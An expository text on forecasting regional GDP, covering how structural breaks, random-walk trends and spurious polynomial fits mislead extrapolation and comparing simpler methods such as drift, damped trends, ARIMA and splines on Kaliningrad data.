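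Whether to drop the years before a break depends on the size of the break, the noise and the degree. Suppose again that a closure permanently lowered output in the last seven of 15 years, and that the analyst wants a forecast five years ahead. A line fitted to all 15 years has a bias of two-thirds of the drop. A line fitted only to the last seven has no bias, but the variance of its height is 2.43σ² instead of 0.58σ², where σ² is the variance of the yearly noise. The long window therefore has the smaller expected squared error as long as

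(2D/3)² < (2.43 − 0.58)σ²,

which means a drop D of less than about twice the standard deviation of the noise. For the €50 billion region with yearly noise of €1 billion, the limit is €2 billion, or 4% of output.

For a cubic, the same comparison gives a limit of about €12 billion. The long window remains better even after a loss of a fifth of the region's output, because the value of a cubic fitted to seven years has a standard error of about €32 billion five years ahead. Shortening the window is therefore not a realistic way to handle a break when fitting a cubic. One alternative is to keep all the years and add a term that equals 0 before the break and 1 afterwards, which requires estimating one more coefficient. Both approaches require the analyst to know when the break happened and to believe that its effect is permanent.

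When a break is recent, there are not yet seven undisturbed years to fit. Ukraine had only four yearly figures from the war, for 2022 to 2025, and a cubic passes exactly through any four points. The cubic's forecast for 2026 is a weighted sum of those figures, with weights of −1, 4, −6 and 4, so a 1% revision to real GDP in 2024 would move the forecast by almost 6%.

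## Trends that are themselves random

In many models of GDP, each shock has a permanent effect, so the trend shifts a little every year, not just once as in a structural break. A polynomial fitted to such a series can have a high R² and highly significant coefficients even though the series has no fixed trend.

### One recession, two kinds of trend

A deterministic trend is a fixed function of time to which a series returns after a shock. The simplest case is a straight line:

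yₜ = a + bt + uₜ,

where uₜ is the year's deviation from the line. A share φ of each deviation, smaller than 1, carries over into the next year, and a new shock eₜ is added to it. With a stochastic trend, shocks shift the trend permanently. The standard example is the random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + b + eₜ.

Each value is the previous year's value plus the average yearly increase, b, and a shock. The equation has no term that brings the series back towards a line.

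Suppose a region's output starts at 100 and normally grows by 2 a year, and a recession reduces it by 6 in year 1. In the series with a deterministic trend, half of each deviation from the trend remains the next year.

| Year | No recession | Deterministic trend | Stochastic trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 | 104 | 101 | 98 |
| 3 | 106 | 104.5 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 109.6 | 104 |
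| 10 | 120 | 120.0 | 114 |

With a deterministic trend, output grows faster than normal until it is back on the line, whereas with a stochastic trend it resumes normal growth but stays permanently 6 below its old path. A forecaster in year 1 would therefore predict a rise of 5 for the next year under the deterministic model and 2 under the stochastic one.

The models also imply different forecast uncertainty. If φ is 0.5 and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of output around the line never exceeds about 1.15σ, however distant the year. In a random walk the shocks accumulate, so the standard deviation of the forecast error is σ times the square root of the horizon, or 3.2σ after ten years, even if the forecaster knows b exactly. Economists say that a random walk has a unit root because the coefficient on yₜ₋₁ is 1.

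### The dispute over national output

*Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends*, a handbook chapter, traces the idea of random trends to 1948, when Orcutt concluded that many yearly US series followed an equation for their changes, with no tendency to return to a trend line. Nelson and Plosser (1982) brought the question to the centre of macroeconomics in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*. According to Simkins in *Business cycles, trends, and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, they used tests developed by Dickey and Fuller and argued persuasively that a wide variety of series looked more like random walks than like fluctuations around a simple fixed trend.

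In its basic form, the Dickey–Fuller test fits the equation

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = α + βt + γyₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

If output returns to a line, growth tends to be slow after a year above the line and fast after a year below it, so γ is negative. In a random walk with drift, γ is zero. The test starts from the hypothesis that γ is zero and rejects it only if the estimate is far enough below zero. A series treated as a random walk may therefore be one for which the test was inconclusive.

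Simkins notes that the result can depend heavily on which kind of fixed trend the test allows as the alternative. Pierre Perron argued in 1989 that most of the same series return to a fixed trend once that trend may break at the crash of 1929 or the oil shock of 1973. Cheung, in *Aggregate output dynamics in the twentieth century*, likewise found that temporary deviations from a shifting growth trend describe yearly output in the G7 countries better than a unit root does. But an analyst who chooses the breaks after seeing the data makes a fixed trend look better than it is. Even if the breaks are real, they help a forecaster only up to the present. A trend that breaks at unforeseeable dates carries the same risk of permanent error as a random walk, although its shifts are rarer and larger.

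Other work suggests that the data cannot settle the question. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, examined how the tests perform in samples as short as the real ones, using models estimated from the same data. For many series, the fixed-trend model and the random walk implied very different lasting effects of a shock, yet the tests could not distinguish them. Stock, in *Confidence intervals for the largest autoregressive root in U.S. macroeconomic time series*, estimated a range for the root instead of testing whether it equals 1, and the ranges were typically wide. DeJong and Whiteman, in *Reconsidering 'trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series'*, found that for many of the series, a Bayesian would have to believe beforehand that a fixed trend is very improbable in order to conclude that the series is a random walk. Without that prior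 belief, the data generally favoured the fixed trend.

### Why a random walk looks like a curve

Neighbouring values of a random walk share all past shocks but one, so the series wanders away from its starting point in small steps. Over any window, it shows long rises and falls that a low-degree polynomial can follow.

*Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) reports that a straight line fitted to a random walk without drift has an expected R² of about 0.44. This value does not depend on the length of the series, because a long random walk, once rescaled, has the same general shape as a short one. For independent noise around a constant level, the expected R² is 1/(n − 1), which is 0.04 for 25 years of annual data and shrinks as the series gets longer.

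Nelson and Kang also report that the residuals, the gaps between the data and the line, vary only about 14% as much as the original series. This is far less than the 56% of variation that an R² of 0.44 leaves unexplained, probably because R² measures variation from the average of the series, while the 14% figure measures it from the starting value. In theory, the squared gaps from the line average 2/15, or about 13%, of the squared distances from the starting value.

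Higher powers raise the fit further. If an analyst fits polynomials of degree d to many long random walks and pools the results, the share of variation around the average that remains unexplained is

¾[1/(2d + 1) + 1/(2d + 3)].

A line therefore reproduces 60% of the variation, a quadratic 74%, a cubic 81% and a sixth-degree polynomial 89%, even though none of these series has a trend. The figure for the line is higher than Nelson and Kang's 0.44 because pooling gives more weight to the series that wander furthest.

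Drift in a random walk pushes the R² of a fitted line close to 1. If a random walk grows by 2% a year on average, with yearly shocks of 2%, a line fitted to 25 years of its logarithms has an R² of about 0.97. A random walk with the same average increase and size of shocks as Kaliningrad's output per head from 2010 to 2016 would also give about 0.97 over seven years. The line fitted to the actual data had an R² of 0.956, so its close fit is no evidence that output per head follows a fixed line.

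Subtracting the fitted line from a random walk also leaves residuals that appear to follow a cycle. In *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (1981), Nelson and Kang show that the main period of this cycle is 0.83 times the length of the sample, so it would last about 21 years with 25 years of data and about 41 years with 50. An analyst with 25 years of data could easily mistake it for a long investment cycle and extend it into the forecast.

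### Significance tests that find trends everywhere

Statistical software reports a t-statistic for each coefficient, the estimate divided by its standard error. A value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant at the 5% level, meaning it would occur in only 5% of samples if the true coefficient were zero. The usual formula for the standard error assumes independent noise, but in a driftless random walk of 25 years, the slope of a fitted line varies between samples about six times as much as the formula gives.

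Longer series make this worse. Durlauf and Phillips (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, showed that when an analyst wrongly includes a fixed time trend, the estimated slope approaches its true value of zero, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But the reported standard error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, so the t-statistic grows in proportion to √n. In *Challenges of Trending Time Series Econometrics*, Phillips explains that when the true trend is stochastic, the probability that a fitted polynomial trend is statistically significant approaches one as the sample grows.

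Phillips, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend*, measured the error rate by simulating 10,000 random walks of 200 values each. They fitted between one and 40 sine curves, rather than powers of time, to each walk and tested one curve's coefficient at the 5% level. The trend was significant in an ordinary t-test in roughly 88% to 100% of the samples, and the rate rose with the number of curves.

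The same simulations cover a more robust version of the test, which allows for errors that persist for much of the sample. With ordinary critical values (the thresholds for calling a result significant), it also detected false trends in more than three-quarters of the samples. Critical values designed for the robust test control its error rate as long as the number of trend terms stays fixed. If the analyst keeps adding terms as the sample grows, they eventually appear significant even under this test.

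Phillips and Durlauf found that standard F-tests, which test several coefficients at once, discriminate poorly between a fixed trend and a random walk, but that the Durbin–Watson statistic is informative. This statistic is the sum of squared yearly changes in the residuals divided by the sum of the squared residuals. It is close to 2 for independent errors and falls towards 0 when a line is fitted to a long random walk. Its typical value is about 0.6 for a random walk of 25 years, which is low enough to notice, but about 1.7 for one of seven years, so it hardly helps to detect a random walk in a series as short as the Kaliningrad sample.

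McCallum, in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, objects that a conscientious researcher would see such signs and refit the equation with a correction for autocorrelation, the tendency of errors to persist. In his simulations of several typical relationships, mainly between two random walks, the corrected tests had error rates very close to the right ones. For a trend in time, however, Nelson and Kang found that a common correction, the Cochrane–Orcutt method, only partly removes the bias towards finding a trend. Canjels and Watson (1994) also found that this method performs poorly for straight-line trends with highly persistent errors.

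### A random walk as a sum of fixed curves

Phillips later gave a deeper reason why trend terms fit so well. Let r be the position in the sample window, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. When a driftless random walk has many small steps, its path approaches a continuous process called Brownian motion, which has the exact form

B(r) = ω√2 Σ ξₖ sin[(k − ½)πr]/((k − ½)π), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

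Here ω measures the size of the shocks, and the ξₖ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The sine curves are the same for every random walk, but the numbers that multiply them differ and are unknown until the path is complete.

In a random walk, the slowest sine curve, a quarter of a wave that only rises or only falls across the window, accounts for 81% of the average squared distance from the starting value. The next two account for 9% and 3%, so the walk looks smooth from a distance and a few terms reproduce most of it.

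A stochastic trend can be written as a sum of functions of time with random coefficients. Phillips (1998), in *New Tools for Understanding Spurious Regressions*, proved that regressing such a trend on functions of time reproduces part of this sum with a few terms, and all of it as the number of terms grows with the sample. The fitted coefficients remain random even as data accumulate, because they describe the one path that happened to occur. In *Challenges of Trending Time Series Econometrics*, Phillips fitted 175 functions of time to 285 yearly values of British producer prices from 1718 to 2002, and the fitted curve tracked prices closely.

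Phillips therefore still sees some use in such regressions, which describe the path validly and can reveal when two series move together. But a valid description of the sample need not contain any information about later years. Each sine curve is symmetrical around r = 1, the last observation, so extrapolating their sum retraces the sample backwards. If a region had just grown for 25 years, the forecast would have it shrink along the same path for the next 25.

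In *The Mysteries of Trend* (2010), Phillips reports that predictions built from trend functions can, in the limit, behave like forecasts of a series whose future changes are unpredictable. This requires treating the coefficients as random, rather than as constants that will still hold next year, as in an ordinary trendline.

### What a trend term costs

Even a forecaster who knows the form of the trend has to estimate its coefficients. Ploberger and Phillips (2003), in *Empirical Limits for Time Series Econometric Models*, asked how close a fitted model can come to the process that generated the data. They compared the probabilities that the model and the true process assign to the observed series. In large samples, the gap between the logarithms of these probabilities has a lower bound of the form

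(K/2) ln n,

where n is the number of observations and K depends on the type of regressors as well as their number. The result covers stationary series, which fluctuate around a constant level, as well as random walks and groups of series that share a random trend. It is a large-sample result for models with a limited number of unknown coefficients. Ploberger and Phillips extend it to models of the wrong form, provided that the analyst selects them by good principles.

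A simple calculation for a polynomial with independent noise of variance σ² shows why powers of time are expensive. Suppose the analyst refits the curve every year and forecasts the next value. With n years of data, estimating the coefficient on a stationary regressor adds about σ²/n to the expected squared error. The coefficient on the power tʲ adds about (2j + 1)σ²/n, so t costs three times as much as a stationary regressor, t² five times and t³ seven times. Adding up these costs as the series lengthens turns 1/n into ln n, and converting squared errors into log-probabilities divides them by 2σ². A polynomial of degree d, including its constant, therefore has

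K = 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2d + 1) = (d + 1)².

K is 4 for a line and 16 for a cubic. A model with a constant and three stationary regressors has the same number of coefficients as the cubic, four, but its K is only 4.

Trend terms add more to forecast error than stationary regressors do, even though long series allow the trend coefficients to be estimated more precisely. Phillips explains that the best forecast involves the coefficient multiplied by the trend function, so even a tiny error in the coefficient matters.

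A second theorem by Ploberger and Phillips sets a bound of the same form on how close any feasible forecast can come to the best possible one. The bound holds even when the forecaster knows the correct form of the trend. The formula omits constants that matter in a series of 25 values, so K is better for ranking models than for predicting the size of their errors.

The ordinary BIC does not account for these differences, because it adds the same penalty, ln n, for every coefficient. If the penalty for the coefficient of tʲ were (2j + 1) ln n, the scores for Kaliningrad's seven years would be 46.5 for the line, 52.9 for the quadratic, 52.5 for the cubic and 67.6 for the quartic. The line would then have the lowest score of the four, whereas the quartic had the lowest ordinary BIC.

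### Jumps at the start and intervals that are too narrow

The next table compares the stated and actual uncertainty of forecasts from polynomials fitted to 25 years of data from a random walk with drift. The "stated" columns give the typical standard error from the textbook formula, and the "actual" columns give the true standard deviation of the forecast error. All figures are multiples of σ, the standard deviation of a single year's shock.

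| Forecast | 1 year, stated | 1 year, actual | 5 years, stated | 5 years, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.45 | 1.99 | 1.51 | 3.12 |
| Quadratic | 1.31 | 1.76 | 1.66 | 3.99 |
| Cubic | 1.32 | 1.74 | 2.63 | 6.17 |
| Latest value plus average yearly change | – | 1.02 | – | 2.46 |

Five years ahead, the textbook intervals for all three polynomials are at most half as wide as they should be. The formula assumes that future values will stay about as close to the curve as past ones did, but a random walk does not tend to return to the curve and drifts away from it. Phillips describes this as familiar to forecasters, who see new data move further from the model as the horizon lengthens.

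Most of the line's error one year ahead comes from its starting point. A least-squares line passes through the middle of the data and usually misses the latest value, by a typical 1.67σ in this example. The forecast therefore begins with a jump from the last observation back to the line. A random walk gives no reason to expect that jump, because the latest value contains all the useful information about the level of the series.

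For example, the line fitted to Kaliningrad's output per head for 2010 to 2016 rises by 32 thousand roubles a year, but its value for 2016 is 403 thousand, when the actual figure was 425 thousand. Its forecast for 2017 is 435 thousand, only 10 thousand above the actual 2016 figure, whereas output per head grew by 26 thousand.

Quadratics and cubics bend towards the latest values, so their forecasts start closer to the last observation and are slightly more accurate than the straight line's one year ahead. By year five, the error from their extra curvature outweighs this advantage. A quadratic or cubic can therefore do reasonably well in a test of one-year forecasts and still be a bad choice for a five-year plan.

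If the trend is a fixed line but deviations from it persist, a trendline forecast is only partly wrong to jump straight back to the line. For example, if half of each deviation carries over to the next year, the forecast should keep half of the gap between the latest observation and the line next year, and a quarter of it the year after.

### Testing for a unit root before forecasting

Forecasters can test for a unit root and use a fixed trend if the test rejects it, or yearly changes if it does not, but with regional data the test will seldom reject. Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock calculated in 1996 the highest power that any test at the 5% level can have in large samples when the series may have a linear trend. The best possible test has a 50% chance of detecting a return to trend when n(1 − φ) is 13.5, where n is the number of yearly values and φ is the share of each deviation that survives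 into the next year. That corresponds to a φ of 0.10 with 15 values, 0.46 with 25 and 0.55 with 30. If φ is 0.8, a test on 25 values will usually miss the return to trend.

Phillips (1998) showed in a working paper that the critical values of unit-root tests grow without limit as the analyst adds more functions of time, because such functions can represent a stochastic trend. Rejecting a unit root therefore takes stronger evidence when the test allows for a cubic trend than when it allows for a linear one.

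A weak unit-root test can still help in choosing a forecasting model. Diebold and Kilian (2000), in *Unit-Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, compared three strategies for series with a linear trend and persistent deviations: always forecasting from changes, always forecasting from levels with a fitted trend, and using a unit-root test to choose between the two. Choosing by test routinely gave more accurate forecasts than always using changes, and under some conditions it was also more accurate than always using levels. The test most often fails when φ is close to 1, but the two models then give similar forecasts over short horizons, so picking the wrong one has little effect on accuracy there.

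The method used to estimate the trend also affects forecasts. Ng and Vogelsang (2002), in *Forecasting Autoregressive Time Series in the Presence of Deterministic Components*, found that subtracting a least-squares trend before modelling the deviations gives much less precise forecasts when the deviations are highly persistent. They also tested generalised least squares, which allows for that persistence while fitting the trend. It tended to forecast better across fifteen macroeconomic series, and combining it with a unit-root test could sharply reduce errors for very persistent series.

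On 15 to 30 yearly values, however, the test rarely rejects, so a rule based on it will usually lead to forecasting from changes. If the series is a fixed line plus independent noise, adding the average yearly change to the latest of 25 values gives a larger standard error than using a fitted line, by 34% one year ahead and 41% five years ahead. If the series is a random walk with drift, using the line instead raises the standard error by 95% one year ahead and 27% five years ahead, and using a cubic raises it by 71% and 151%.

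## Simpler and more restrained ways to extrapolate

A forecaster with one short series has several alternatives to a fitted polynomial. They differ mainly in where the forecast starts and how growth continues from there. In the equations below, year n is the latest of the n observed years, ŷ is a forecast and k is the number of years ahead. The Kaliningrad examples again use the figures for 2010 to 2016, in thousands of roubles per head.

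### Last value, drift and straight lines

The simplest method repeats the latest value:

ŷₙ₊ₖ = yₙ.

A no-change forecast assumes that future changes will average zero, so its path is flat. For Kaliningrad, it gives 425 for every year after 2016, which is fairly close to the 2017 value of 451 but far below the 2021 value of 659.7.

A random walk with drift adds the average past yearly change:

ŷₙ₊ₖ = yₙ + k(yₙ − y₁)/(n − 1).

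The drift method assumes that output will keep growing from its latest value by the average past yearly amount, so its forecast is a straight line. The teaching notes *Simple Forecast Methods* define the drift as the average of all the yearly changes. Those changes add up to the last value minus the first, so the values in between don't affect the drift. Kaliningrad's drift is 216.2/6, or about 36 a year, which gives forecasts of 461 for 2017 and 605 for 2021.

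Starting from the latest value makes a forecast less reliable when that value is unusual or later revised. A 1% revision to the 2016 figure moves the drift forecast for 2021 by 7.8, compared with 4.3 for a least-squares line.

The least-squares line, ŷₙ₊ₖ = a + b(n + k), also adds a constant amount each year, but it assumes that output will return to the fitted line. Its forecasts are 435 and 564.

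A log-linear trend, ln ŷₙ₊ₖ = a + b(n + k), assumes growth by a constant percentage instead of a constant amount, so its path curves upwards. For Kaliningrad, b is 0.106, or growth of 11.2% a year, and the forecasts are 457 and 698. The forecast for 2020, 628, was 98 too high. Much of that growth is probably inflation, since the series is apparently in current prices. By 2026 the trend reaches almost 1,190, while the drift forecast is 785. A log-linear trend is therefore a cautious choice only if the region could sustain the fitted growth rate.

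### Letting growth return to its average

An autoregression on growth forecasts next year's growth from this year's. In its simplest form,

gₙ₊₁ = m + φ(gₙ − m),

where g is the growth rate, m its long-run average and φ the share of this year's deviation that carries over. It assumes that unusually fast or slow growth fades. Applying the equation k times gives gₙ₊ₖ = m + φᵏ(gₙ − m), so with φ between 0 and 1 the forecast moves steadily towards m.

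Suppose growth averages 2%, the latest figure is 5% and φ is 0.5. Output starts at 100.

| Years ahead | Forecast growth | Forecast output | Output at constant 2% | Output at constant 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 103.5 | 102.0 | 105.0 |
| 2 | 2.75% | 106.3 | 104.0 | 110.3 |
| 3 | 2.4% | 108.9 | 106.1 | 115.8 |
| 5 | 2.1% | 113.6 | 110.4 | 127.6 |

Growth returns to its average, but output stays permanently about 3% above its old path. The extra growth adds up to φ/(1 − φ) times the initial deviation, which here is 3 percentage points.

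If m is zero, output itself levels off. Pollock, in *Forecasting an Integated Autoregressive Process*, derives the level it approaches, (yₙ − φyₙ₋₁)/(1 − φ), where φ now applies to yearly changes in y. He compares the path to that of a particle in a viscous medium, which comes to rest once nothing strikes it. With φ at 0.5, Kaliningrad's output would level off at 490, which it passed in 2018. For a growing economy, the forecaster needs a realistic m.

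The method estimates φ poorly on short series. Seven yearly values give six growth rates and only five pairs of successive rates. For Kaliningrad, those pairs give a φ of −0.12 with a standard error of 0.46, so they provide almost no information about φ. The resulting forecasts, 467 and 705, are essentially what average growth from 2017 on would give.

### Damping the trend

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the series' level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation. Its forecasts are flat. Holt's method adds a running estimate of the trend, and Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, add a damping factor φ:

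Sₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(Sₜ₋₁ + φTₜ₋₁)

Tₜ = β(Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)φTₜ₋₁

ŷₙ₊ₖ = Sₙ + (φ + φ² + … + φᵏ)Tₙ.

S is the level and T is the yearly trend. The weights α and β, between 0 and 1, set how quickly the two estimates respond to new data. When φ is 1, the forecast is Holt's straight line. When φ is between 0 and 1, each yearly increase is smaller than the one before, and the forecast levels off at Sₙ + φTₙ/(1 − φ). A φ above 1 makes the forecast grow exponentially, which Gardner and McKenzie say is probably dangerous in an automatic system.

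The method assumes that trends tend to die out. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, model this by giving the current trend a probability φ of surviving each year. The probability that it lasts k years is then φᵏ, and the forecast multiplies the increase in year k by this same factor. If φ is 0.9, trends last ten years on average.

A simple version for the Kaliningrad data uses the latest value as the level, the average yearly change of 36 as the trend, and 0.9 for φ. It forecasts 457 for 2017 and 558 for 2021, with a ceiling of 749. The forecasts are within 8 of the actual figures through 2020, but the 2021 forecast is 102 too low because output jumped that year. With φ at 0.8, the ceiling is 569, which output passed in 2021.

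Seven values are too few to determine which φ is right, and even longer yearly series may not be enough. In 2009, Gardner and McKenzie fitted the damped trend to the 3,003 series of a forecasting competition and recorded which special case the best-fitting parameters produced. The type of trend that appeared depended on the choice of starting values. With starting values from a line fitted to the whole series, 24% of the annual series gave a random walk with drift and 21% gave the version with damped drift. With starting values from only the first five observations, the shares were 8% and 18%.

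Damping also makes forecasts too low when growth continues. Gardner and McKenzie (1985) describe a commercial system that damped every trend, more strongly in noisier series. Its long-range forecasts ran well below the actual values of series with strong trends. For GDP, the ceiling that damping imposes is hard to defend over decades. Forecasters can avoid it by damping only the difference between recent and long-run growth, as an autoregression on growth does.

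### ARIMA models and the polynomials they forecast

Most of these methods belong to one family, the autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models. The modeller first takes differences of the series d times, replacing each value with its change from the previous one. The differenced series w then follows

wₜ = c + φ₁wₜ₋₁ + … + φₚwₜ₋ₚ + eₜ + θ₁eₜ₋₁ + … + θ_q eₜ₋q,

where c is a constant and the e's are shocks. The label ARIMA(p, d, q) gives the number of past values, differences and past shocks. The model assumes that, after differencing, the series fluctuates around a fixed level and keeps the same relation to its own past.

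Repeating the last value is the best forecast for an ARIMA(0,1,0) model without a constant. According to the course chapter *ARIMA Models*, a random walk with drift is the same model with a constant, and simple exponential smoothing corresponds to ARIMA(0,1,1). Gardner and McKenzie show that the damped trend corresponds to ARIMA(1,1,2) and Holt's undamped trend to ARIMA(0,2,2). An autoregression on growth is ARIMA(1,1,0) with a constant, fitted to the logarithm of the series.

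The textbook chapter *Non-seasonal ARIMA models* sets out what these models forecast in the long run:

| Differences, d | Without a constant | With a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zero | Mean of the data |
| 1 | A constant level | A straight line |
| 2 | A straight line | A quadratic |

Once the effects of recent shocks have faded, an ARIMA model that differences the series d times forecasts a d-th difference of zero, or a fixed number if the model includes a constant. Each differencing lowers a polynomial's degree by one, so a d-th difference of zero means the forecast follows a polynomial of degree d − 1 or less. A fixed nonzero difference raises the degree to d. Using ARIMA therefore still means extrapolating a polynomial, usually of degree 0 or 1.

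The drift method and a least-squares line give different forecasts partly because the drift method starts from the last observation, which a least-squares line need not pass through. R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R* explains that in an ARIMA model with one difference and no constant, the last few observations determine the level of the long-run forecast. With a constant, the forecast's slope is the mean of the yearly changes. In the Kaliningrad forecasts for 2021, the drift method is 41 above the least-squares line. About 22 of that comes from starting at the actual 2016 value and 19 from the steeper slope.

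Anchoring the cubic to the actual 2016 figure would not have fixed its forecast. Its fitted value for that year, 426, is already almost exactly right, yet its forecast for 2021 is 1,544. The error comes from the cubic's curvature, which ARIMA models avoid only as long as the order of differencing, d, is small.

Differencing twice brings back part of the danger. ARIMA(0,2,0) without a constant extends the line through the last two observations:

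ŷₙ₊ₖ = yₙ + k(yₙ − yₙ₋₁).

Differencing twice, with no other terms in the model, extends the line through the last two observations. For Kaliningrad, the forecast therefore repeats the unusually large 2016 increase of 65 every year. If the noise is independent from year to year, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 2.4 times that of the noise one year ahead and 7.9 times five years ahead, compared with 6.0 times for a cubic fitted to 15 years. Holt's method reduces this error by estimating the slope from more than two years. Even if yearly growth follows a random walk, so that differencing twice is correct, the standard deviation of the forecast error after five years is 7.4 times that of a single shock, compared with 2.2 times when the series itself is a random walk. Adding a constant makes the problem worse because the long-run forecast becomes quadratic.

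| Method | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 425 | 425 |
| Random walk with drift | 461 | 605 |
| Straight line | 435 | 564 |
| Log-linear trend | 457 | 698 |
| Autoregression on growth | 467 | 705 |
| Damped drift, φ = 0.9 | 457 | 558 |
| Two differences, no constant | 490 | 752 |
| Two differences, with a constant | 494 | 809 |
| Cubic | 530 | 1,544 |
| Actual | 451 | 659.7 |

The log-linear trend comes closest in 2021, but that year's 24% jump favours methods that forecast fast growth. Over 2017 to 2022, its RMSE is 63, compared with 32 for the random walk with drift and 53 for the straight line. One region and one forecast origin are not enough to rank the methods, but the table shows that the simple methods' errors can be much smaller than the cubic's. The worst of the simple methods misses 2021 by 235, while the cubic misses it by 884.

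### Polynomials under restraint

The best argument for polynomials is that growth sometimes does bend, as it does when a poor region catches up with richer ones. With 25 years of data, a quadratic allows for the bend, and its error multiplier one year ahead is only 1.19, compared with 1.08 for a line. A low degree and a short horizon limit how much the forecast magnifies noise, but the forecaster still does not know when the bend will end.

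Giving recent years more weight deals with a different fault, the gap between the curve and the latest values. Discounted least squares minimises

Σ δʲ(yₙ₋ⱼ − curve at n − j)²,

where j counts years back from the latest one and δ is below 1. For a straight line refitted every year, this is a form of exponential smoothing that Brown recommended in 1963, so weighted polynomials and smoothing methods overlap. With δ at 0.7, the line's forecasts for Kaliningrad improve from 435 to 446 for 2017 and from 564 to 589 for 2021. The cubic's barely change, from 530 to 525 and from 1,544 to 1,470. Weighting also discards information. With this δ, seven years are worth about five equally weighted ones for estimating an average.

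Shrinking the high-order coefficients limits the curvature directly. Suppose a quadratic's true coefficient on t² is c and its estimate has standard error s. If the forecaster multiplies the estimate by r, leaving the fitted line underneath unchanged, the term's contribution to the expected squared forecast error is proportional to

r²s² + (1 − r)²c².

Setting r to 0 gives the line, and setting it to 1 gives the full quadratic. The best value is c²/(c² + s²). When c equals s, the line and the quadratic do equally well, and halving the coefficient halves this part of the error compared with either. Halving Kaliningrad's quadratic term gives 449 for 2017 and 637 for 2021, closer to the actual figures than the line or the full quadratic. That is partly luck, because nobody knew c in 2016. Over a long enough horizon, the quadratic term will still dominate the forecast, even after it has been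 shrunk.

A natural cubic spline removes that last problem. It joins cubic pieces smoothly within the sample and continues as a straight line beyond the first and last observations. A natural spline through all seven Kaliningrad values forecasts 499 for 2017 and 797 for 2021, compared with 1,016 and 78,127 for the degree-6 polynomial. The straight line keeps the forecasts from growing this fast, but its slope, 74 a year, is twice the average increase and depends heavily on the last two or three observations. A penalty on curvature makes the slope less sensitive to them, though the forecaster then has to choose the penalty instead of the degree. As the penalty grows, the spline approaches the least-squares line.

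A more ambitious approach uses information from other series. In *Gaussian Processes for Local Polynomial Forecasting of Time Series*, Fendick (2016) estimates the slope and curvature of several series together. The method uses a Gaussian process, a probability model for whole curves in which any set of values follows a joint normal distribution. Fendick estimates the slopes at successive dates, then treats those slopes as data to estimate how they change, and repeats this step for higher orders.

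He tested the method on ten simulated sine waves with a period of 1,000 steps and identical added noise, forecasting 100 steps ahead. Each score below is the average absolute error divided by that of repeating the last value, so a score above 1 is worse than using no trend. The window is how many steps back a least-squares fit starts.

| Degree | Least squares, window 10 | Gaussian process, window 10 | Least squares, window 200 | Gaussian process, window 200 |
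|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.49 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 93.57 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 3,653.75 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

With the short window, the higher degree makes the least-squares forecast much worse and the Gaussian-process forecast slightly better. This shows that a local cubic can forecast well from noisy data, but the conditions were very favourable because all ten series have the same noise, and comparing the series reveals it. When Fendick gave the first-order method only one series and a window of 50, its score was 1.5, compared with 0.59 for all ten. Without noise, least squares with a cubic did slightly better than the Gaussian-process method, at 0.01 against 0.03.

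The comparison is also uneven at higher degrees. A quadratic forecast with a window of 10 needs slope estimates for 11 dates, each based on the ten steps before it, so it uses 21 samples, while least squares uses 11. The first-order forecasts use the same samples as least squares and still show a large gain, so the extra history does not explain all of the improvement. Neighbouring regions share national booms and recessions, but each also has its own shocks, which this method cannot cancel by comparing regions. Fendick also tried giving recent samples more weight in the least-squares fits and found no substantial improvement with short windows.

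### Estimating how far ahead a trend deserves trust

Forecasters can also keep the fitted trend but limit how far ahead they extrapolate it. Żebrowski, Jonas and Jarnicka (2017) propose estimating this limit, which they call the "explainable outreach" of the data, from the series' own past in *Towards Handling Uncertainty in Prognostic Scenarios*, a working paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis.

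The procedure fits a polynomial of a chosen degree to a block of consecutive years, extends its prediction interval beyond the block, and counts how many of the following observations fall inside. If the trend still holds, each observation has a 95% chance of falling inside a 95% interval. The outreach ends just before the probability of a count that low or lower drops below 5%. One miss never ends the outreach, but a second does if it comes within seven years of the end of the block. The analyst moves the block forward by a year, repeats the exercise to the end of the data, and uses the past outreaches to estimate the outreach of a forecast that starts now. Żebrowski and colleagues score each outreach by dividing its length by the final width of the interval, so a long forecast with a wide interval scores low.

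Kaliningrad's first block, 2010 to 2016, illustrates the calculation. The line's interval contains every figure from 2017 to 2022 except the one for 2021, so its outreach is at least six years. A stricter version that stops at the first miss gives four years. The cubic misses both 2017 and 2018, and its outreach is one year. The quadratic's interval contains every figure, but only because it is almost 700 thousand roubles wide by 2022, compared with 169 thousand for the line.

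Żebrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five kinds of trend. High-degree fits often had unlimited outreach because their intervals widened so quickly that later data could not fall outside them. Żebrowski and colleagues recommend straight lines over higher degrees and at least ten observations per coefficient, which is 20 years of annual data for a line and 30 for a quadratic. A Spanish region with 25 annual values could therefore use only a line. Its forecasts could start after years 20 to 24, which gives five origins, and the last would leave one year for testing.

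They also applied the method to global carbon dioxide data for 1959 to 2011. For yearly emissions, lines fitted to 25-year blocks usually had an outreach of no more than about five years. For atmospheric concentration, which follows a much smoother curve, lines fitted to 20-year blocks typically had an outreach of two to six years. Quadratics did not extend the outreach in either case.

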